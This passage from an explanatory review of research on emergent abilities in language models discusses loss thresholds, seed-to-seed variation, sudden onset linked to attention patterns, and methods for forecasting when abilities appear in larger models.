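Berti and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment in which Gu and others mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. Below a certain model size, or below a certain share of biographies, models memorised almost none of the facts. The change with model size was sharp, and it appeared in the loss, a continuous measure, as well as in accuracy. The experiment tested recall of facts stored in a model's weights, so it is only indirect evidence about learning from a prompt.

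Well-chosen measures can reduce irregular scaling but not eliminate it, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *Small-Scale Experiments*.

### A tipping point in the loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, the most detailed reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, plots scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested copies saved about every 43 billion tokens on 12 datasets.

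On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models scored no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K math problems.

Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model passed the tipping point after enough training. Du and colleagues also trained 28 models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four tests. So in these experiments the onset depended on how well a model had learned to predict text, which improved with more parameters or more training.

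To check whether the scoring method caused the tipping point, they retested MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The average probability of the correct option stayed flat and then rose at the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score results were less clear because the score had already improved somewhat before the tipping point.

Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement is not real progress. Take a model that ignores the question and always gives option A a probability of 100%. With four equally common answers, it is right a quarter of the time, for a score of 0, and wrong otherwise, for a score of 2. Its average is 1.5. A second model also ignores the question but gives each option 25%, so its score is

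$$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times (0 - 0.25)^2 = 0.75$$

A model can therefore halve its Brier score without learning anything about which answers are right. Only a score below 0.75 shows that it does better than guessing.

They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks shown, and only the largest LaMDA model does better. On this reading, the smooth curves mostly show small models becoming less overconfident, and the jump is still there.

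This is a strong objection to one of the three tests. But Du and colleagues found curves that bend rather than jump, and they write that performance "gradually climbs" after the tipping point. Berti and colleagues overstate the same improvement by describing it as abrupt.

On exams like MMLU, scores may also stay flat at first because a model has to learn to answer with the letter of an option before its knowledge of the subject can raise its score. That can't be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tests that improved late are harder. Their figure of 2.2 applies only to their data and tokenizer, so it isn't comparable with the loss of other models.

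### The same model, trained again

All these studies trained one model per size, or compared models that someone else had trained once. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, asked what happens when researchers repeat the training with different random seeds. They trained small transformers on two tasks and tested them on longer problems than any in training:

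- **Addition.** The model adds two numbers, with the digits in reverse order and hints that mark their positions. It trains on numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test uses 40. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models of each size.
- **Counting.** Given 5 and 9, the model writes 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. It trains on sequences of up to 30 numbers, and the test uses 60. They trained 250 models of each size.

At many sizes, some models solved the longer problems well and others hardly at all, with few in between, even though they had the same design and training data. A curve with one run per size could therefore show a sudden jump or a steady rise, and Zhao and colleagues found examples of both by picking different seeds.

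As the addition models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. Over the same range, the average accuracy, the share of runs above 20% accuracy, and the average accuracy of those runs all rose much more smoothly.

The distribution itself changed suddenly in one way: highly successful addition models appeared once the network had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity for the task. But most runs at that size still failed, so someone who trained a single model there would probably conclude that the task needed a larger one. On the counting task, models with one layer were almost perfect on the lengths they had trained on but never handled longer sequences, however wide the models were.

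Chance can even make larger models look worse. When Zhao and colleagues widened the counting models, average accuracy first fell and then rose. It fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the successful models kept improving.

To test whether all-or-nothing scoring caused the clusters, they replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token in the answer, averaged over the test problems. This measure is continuous, and it changes smoothly if the model's loss on each token does. The results still formed two clusters.

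### Two clusters in a real language model

Training hundreds of language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues partly reset existing ones instead. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and trained the whole network further on news text mixed with MMLU training questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, with different random weights each time.

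The table shows the smaller model's results. Guessing would score 25%, but a model that doesn't produce a valid answer letter can score lower.

| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | MMLU accuracy of the 0.5-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or more |

With 10% MMLU questions, the larger model consistently reached 25% or more. Increasing either the data or the model's size therefore had a similar effect, moving runs from the failing cluster to the successful one.

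The clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU, where a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). Sometimes groups of weak models were visible in the loss but not in accuracy. But the distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had one smooth peak. This complicates Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal pretraining loss perform equally well. That finding may hold for typical runs but fail near a threshold, where runs with almost the same training loss can end up on different sides of it.

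The experiment has three weaknesses as evidence about in-context learning. "Success" mostly meant answering in the right format, since a model could join the better cluster with a score no higher than guessing. The models trained on MMLU questions, so the experiment didn't test whether they could learn a task from the prompt alone. The larger model also went through its data five times and the smaller one only twice, so size may not explain the whole difference between them.

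Zhao and colleagues found a different pattern when they tested English grammar on small transformers they had trained from scratch themselves. The model had to turn a statement into a question. The correct question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but a model that always moves the first auxiliary verb begins with "Doesn't". The training questions fitted both this rule and the correct one, which moves the main clause's auxiliary.

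With three layers, most of the 80 runs scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%, because the models had learned a definite rule, though not always the right one. So larger models don't always give more similar results from run to run.

Even an average over many runs can rise steeply. When the researchers increased the share of training sentences that favour the correct rule, average accuracy went from almost zero to 80% once that share reached 10%. Zhao and colleagues usually found that the average rose gradually as models grew.

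Poorly chosen hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate, are another source of variation. Lourie and colleagues trained many models with randomly chosen hyperparameters. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings gave a loss close to the best possible, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A small model with ordinary settings is therefore more likely than a large one to perform well below its best, which can make a curve with one run per size too steep.

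### Sudden onset within a single run

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for when an ability appears during training. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, trained with ten random seeds at each size. Each model was saved every 1,000 steps during its 143,000 steps of training, and more often near the start.

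They tested four simple abilities, each with a single prompt: finishing a repeated string, completing a word that appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They counted an ability as present once the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, within 1,000 steps (0.7% of the run). Probability is a continuous measure, so the jump can't be an artifact of scoring. Olsson and colleagues had seen a similar change when induction heads formed.

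The timing of the onset varied widely between seeds. On the repeated string, larger models succeeded earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters. At smaller sizes, only some runs ever succeeded. Identifying the recipient was harder, and most runs still failed at around 124 million parameters.

These results depend on testing one prompt at a time. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model can start to solve different prompts of the same task at different steps. On a benchmark with hundreds of prompts, a model may start to solve each one suddenly while its total score rises gradually. This variation between prompts also helps explain why all ten 160-million-parameter models finished the one repeated string, though Niu and colleagues found that a model of this size copied only 52% of random-token sequences correctly.

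A model can also change quickly on the inside without a visible change in its overall loss. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report this for a 3.6-million-parameter network that learned to write real words instead of fragments.

### What changes inside the model

An attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much a head draws on each earlier position. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether new attention patterns cause the sudden improvement:

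1. They took the first saved copy that could solve a prompt and the copy just before it, which couldn't.
2. They ran the prompt through the later copy and recorded each head's attention pattern.
3. They ran it through the earlier copy but forced one head to use its later pattern, leaving all the other weights alone. They repeated this for each head and measured the change in the probability of the correct token.
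4. They transferred the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect all at once.

The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could. For the repeated string, the heads included an induction head and the previous token head it relies on. So the earlier copy already had most of what it needed, except that its heads did not attend to the right tokens.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) proposes a stricter definition of emergence. As Berti and colleagues describe it, a performance curve alone can't show that an ability is emergent, however steep the curve is. Researchers must also find a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour. The attention experiment provides part of such an explanation for a few elementary abilities, but hardly anyone has looked for one for the tasks on the 2022 list.

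To find out why these patterns are hard to learn, Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks with known solutions. In one task, the input is 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits depends on three of them. An output bit is 1 if an odd number of its three input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The model has to learn which three input bits determine each output bit.

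The total loss fell in steps separated by long flat stretches. Each step came when the model learned which input bits to use for one of the outputs. When the researchers biased the attention towards the right bits from the start, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

Longer inputs made the search harder. In a second task, where each new cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before, the flat stretch grew with the length of the row. With 512 cells, no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. With guidance towards the right cells, the flat stretch lasted only about 100 steps at every length.

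This suggests that larger models acquire abilities sooner partly because they usually have more attention heads, each of which may act as a separate attempt to find the right pattern. The effect of extra parameters depends on where they are added. More heads consistently lowered the loss in both artificial tasks. More layers helped with the rows of cells but made the bit task harder, and networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in the time allowed.

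Training data can also move the onset. Baherwani and colleagues ran a small experiment with 160-million-parameter models, training some of them on artificial sequences before any language. Those models tended to learn to complete repeated words earlier than models that started with ordinary text, but they showed no consistent gain at continuing numbered lists. The experiment used only four seeds, which is few when the timing varies so much by chance.

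### How sudden events add up to a slope

The same process can produce all three kinds of curve. Suppose, for example, that a model has the same chance of acquiring an ability at every training step, and that the average wait halves from each model size to the next larger one. All models train for the same number of steps. A model scores 90% if it has the ability and 5% if it doesn't.

| Size | Average wait, as a multiple of training length | Runs that succeed | Most common score | Average score |
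|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 4 | 22% | 5% | 24% |
| 2 | 2 | 39% | 5% | 38% |
| 3 | 1 | 63% | 90% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 86% | 90% | 78% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 98% | 90% | 88% |

Every successful run has a sudden onset, yet the average score rises steadily with size. If a researcher trains just one model of each size, there is a 59% chance that the graph will show a single clean jump, which could come between any two neighbouring sizes. In more than a third of cases, the score will go up and down as size increases.

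Doubling the length of training would give each model size the success rate of the next size up. So in this example, a small model that lacks the ability at the end of training may lack it only because training stopped too soon. Real models also have a minimum capacity, below which more training doesn't help, as the one-layer counting networks show.

The same reasoning can explain why a language model's overall loss falls smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues support the view that text prediction consists of many separate skills, each of which a model learns abruptly. The steps are easy to see in the task with 16 bits because there are only 16 of them. If a model learned many thousands of skills at different times, the steps would blend into a smooth curve.

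Surveys of many finished models also find gradual trends. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six others and found no sharp transition on any of the 12. But these models came from many developers and had different training data. If each family had a jump at a different size, the combined curve would still look smooth.

The experiments supporting this combined picture all used small models. Baherwani and colleagues trained models of up to 410 million parameters and note that their results may not extend to larger models or more sophisticated abilities. Zhao and colleagues went up to 1.5 billion, but at that size they retrained existing models after resetting only the top layers. Nobody appears to have trained dozens of 13-billion- or 175-billion-parameter models from scratch to see how much their abilities vary.

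It is therefore unknown whether a second 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 would again score 56% on two-digit addition, or whether a model half that size might have done as well by chance. Du and colleagues' three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, all began to improve on the same four tests at about the same loss. This is some evidence that chance affects scores on broad exams less than scores on single skills, but it comes from one run at each size.

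## Can the onset be predicted from smaller models?

Researchers can predict some steep rises in ability from smaller models, though the best-tested forecasts are for abilities the smaller models already show to some degree. Forecasts matter because developers and regulators have to choose tests and safeguards for a large model before anyone has trained it.

A steep curve can still be predictable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, relate accuracy Q to training compute C by

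$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. For example, if α is 0.3 and a small model scores 1%, then successive tenfold increases in compute give 10%, 31%, 56% and 75%. Two accurate scores are enough to calculate the rest. But if chance or a short test makes the first score look like 2%, the same calculation ends at about 62%. And if the small models score zero, there is nothing to calculate from.

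### Predicting the loss first and the accuracy second

Because loss falls smoothly with compute, many forecasters predict a larger model's accuracy in two steps. They first use small models to fit a curve that relates compute to loss, and use it to predict the larger model's loss. They then convert that loss to accuracy with a second fitted curve, which is usually S-shaped. Some replace the general loss with the probability that a model assigns to the correct answers on the test.

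The first step can work very well. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one model in the open Delphi series, reports a preregistered forecast of the final loss of the series' largest model. The forecast was accurate to within 0.2% and used 300 times less compute than that model's 10^23 FLOP training run.

The second step is harder because, below about 10^21 FLOP, the Delphi models' accuracy stays near chance even though the probability they assign to the correct answers rises smoothly. Marin therefore fitted the second curve to models from other developers. This method works only if someone has already built a model with the ability, and it may introduce errors because the other developers' models had different training data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining loss reliably predicts ability as long as the pretraining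 data stay the same.

Krajewski and colleagues argue that the errors of the two steps compound, so they predict accuracy directly from compute. They fitted their formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested it on models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error on 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the GSM8K mathematics problems. But they left out every model that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy, so their method can predict how an ability will grow after its onset but can't predict when the onset will come.

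The same is true of a well-known forecast for GPT-4. OpenAI predicted its performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute, but those models could already solve some of the problems.

### Using fine-tuning to bring the onset forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the harder case, in which every available model is near chance. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the onset appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves it further. They treat a few-shot prompt as the low-data end of this trend:

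1. They took copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, saved at different points in pretraining. Almost all were near chance on the task when tested with a few examples.
2. They fine-tuned these copies on different amounts of data, going down to a few hundred examples.
3. They fitted a curve in which accuracy is flat until the pretraining loss falls to some value E, then rises in a straight line. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

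$$\text{accuracy} = B + A\,\max(E - \text{loss},\ 0), \qquad E = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + c$$

4. They set D to the number of examples in the few-shot prompt. The resulting E is the predicted loss at which few-shot accuracy will begin to rise.

They then compared the prediction with the actual onset in models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss. To test how far ahead the method works, they removed the better-trained copies and repeated the fit. The table shows the largest gap in training compute at which a prediction was still within 0.1 of the true loss.

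| Task | Compute at onset, relative to the best model used in the fit |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

A prediction that only just falls within the 0.1 margin could still be wrong by a large factor in model size. Snell and colleagues estimate that for Meta's Llama 2 models, a fall in loss of about 0.15 corresponds to growing from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. Many of their predictions were much closer than 0.1.

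The Llama 2 estimate is for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Each of the three Llama 2 models solved less than 0.2% of them. Snell and colleagues predicted an onset at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require a larger model trained on the same data.

The method can also compare training datasets. A second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on a different dataset, began to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, with loss measured on the same held-out text for both. The method correctly predicted which version would improve first. A developer could use it to choose between datasets before training a large model.

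### Giving small models part of the solution

Another way to get information from a failing model is to make the test gradually easier. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) does this by revealing part of a worked solution. Suppose the problem is "Three boxes hold 12 pencils each. Ten pencils are lost. How many are left?" A hint might be "The boxes hold 36 pencils in total". A small model that fails the original problem may solve it with this hint, and a slightly better model may need less help.

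They describe accuracy with a single formula for both compute and hints:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\big(F,\ L + (A - L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. F is the score of a model that can't do the task, and L and A are the curve's lower and upper limits. The formula adds the effects of help and compute, so one can substitute for the other. For example, if β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 8, raising H from 0 to 0.5 has the same effect as 100 times more compute. The researchers fit the formula to small models given various amounts of help, then set H to 0 to predict how a larger model will do without help.

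The best result came from the Delphi series on GSM8K. A stronger "teacher" model that had seen the solution provided the help, and H set how much the teacher's predictions influenced each token of the smaller model's answer. Using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the accuracy of the 10^23 FLOP model to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models without help gave a prediction 13 points too low.

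They also tested simpler hints, which show the start of the solution or the solution with some words hidden, on Delphi and four families of finished models. Hints improved the prediction for the largest model in 17 of 19 forecasts. In one case, the two smallest Qwen2.5 models scored nearly zero on AIME, a mathematics competition. The ordinary curve predicted almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

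This is a much longer reach than Snell and colleagues achieved, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The ordinary curve is an easy method to beat, because scores near zero barely constrain it.
- The models being predicted already existed, and the main results leave out cases where every model in a family scored zero. They therefore don't show how often the method predicts a rise that never comes.
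- Luck in individual training runs matters. With one training run at each level of compute, the average error in the teacher experiment was 10.2 points. It fell to 3.3 when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged over several random seeds for the smaller models. They had only one run of the largest model.
- The method needs correct worked solutions, which may not exist for the abilities that a regulator most wants to anticipate.

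### Predicting one ability from others

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined results from 77 public models in 21 families instead of training new ones. They found that three underlying factors account for about 97% of the variation in scores on standard benchmarks. The first, a general ability, accounts for nearly 80%. The second mostly reflects reasoning and the third programming. Within a family, the general factor rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, but some families gain more from the same compute than others.

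They predicted accuracy on a new task by fitting an S-shaped curve that relates it to the three factors. They usually fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested it on 30 models trained with more.

Four of the tasks came from the 2022 list of emergent abilities: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With so many models, the apparent jumps became smooth S-shaped curves. Ruan and colleagues could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to predict where accuracy would rise sharply. These predictions were far more accurate than those based on compute alone. They published their formulas in advance, and the predictions held up well when they checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

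However, these tests used the stronger models' own scores on the standard benchmarks. This approach is useful when a model already exists and a difficult test is expensive to run. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, researchers must first predict its three factors from its planned compute, which adds another source of error. Fitting the curve still requires some models that have begun to succeed at the task.

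### How often the forecasts fail

Successful examples may make prediction look more reliable than it is. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied too much to show a pattern, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

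Small changes in method also altered the results. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models and a different number of answer options. Measuring loss on code instead of web text could change which of two training datasets seemed better.

The 39% figure counts only tasks that fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A task with a clear S-shaped curve counts as a failure, so the other tasks may still be predictable in principle. Studies may also miss trends when the models they compare are too similar. The BoolQ reading test, for example, showed no trend in one study but did in another with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may overcome these problems.

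Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong option, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40% answers correctly if the other three options get 20% each, but wrongly if one of them gets 60%. A forecaster who knows only the probability of the correct option can't tell which will happen, and averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem.

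Researchers measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute in five model families. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the probability of the correct answer among all possible tokens. The share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40% when the score compared the correct answer's probability with only the other listed options, and it was lower still for accuracy. The Brier score, which gives partial credit, did not restore the correlation. So being able to predict a smooth measure does not guarantee being able to predict accuracy.

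In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve, which is less flexible. But this average doesn't show whether the network can predict a rise from chance-level accuracy.

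Forecasts from compute also capture little of the effect of training after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* points out that two teams with the same compute budget can end up with very different models because of this later training.

### Skills appear in a similar order

Knowing which ability comes next would help even if we can't predict when it will appear. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks during the pretraining of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, from four families with different training data. The tasks included copying a string, making a noun plural, naming a country's capital and doing arithmetic in several steps. For each model, they ranked the tasks by when accuracy first passed a threshold, then compared the rankings using rank correlation.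 A correlation of 1 means that two models learned the tasks in the same order, and 0 means that their orders were unrelated.

| A task counts as learned when accuracy reaches | Mean rank correlation between models |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.81 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 |

Models generally learned copying first, then simple changes to letters and words, then translation and factual knowledge, and finally harder reasoning. They agree strongly on this order only when a task counts as learned at a fixed score. Agreement is weaker when the threshold is half of a model's own best score, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can reach that threshold early without being able to do the task. They also tied all the tasks that a model never learned for last place. This may raise the correlations, because two models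 that fail the same hard tasks agree on that part of the list, whatever order they learned the rest in.

Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then writing it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in three it appeared before both. If a component is missing, the more complex skill is therefore probably not about to appear, though this doesn't rule it out.

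Developers can use the order in which skills appear to decide which tests to prepare next, but not to predict whether the next skill will take twice as much training or a hundred times as much, because the timing varied between models. Liu and colleagues could also reconstruct the learning curve of a combined task from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations, with an average error of 7 to 20 points depending on the model. But they extracted those representations from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the method can't be used to predict a skill that no model has yet.

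### Forecasts of in-context learning itself

Most of these forecasts predict a model's total test score, which could improve through better knowledge alone. Snell and colleagues come closest to predicting few-shot ability, but they don't measure how much the examples in the prompt contribute either.

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) isolates learning from examples more directly. Models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters predicted the values of new mathematical functions from examples in the prompt. The two larger models did clearly better than the smallest, but the difference between them was not significant. The paper interprets this as a logarithmic scaling law, in which each doubling of size brings the same improvement. But going from 8 to 14 billion is less than a doubling and going from 14 to 32 billion is more than one, so under that law the second step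 should have brought the larger gain. The results look more like a plateau, and three sizes are too few to predict how a larger model would perform.
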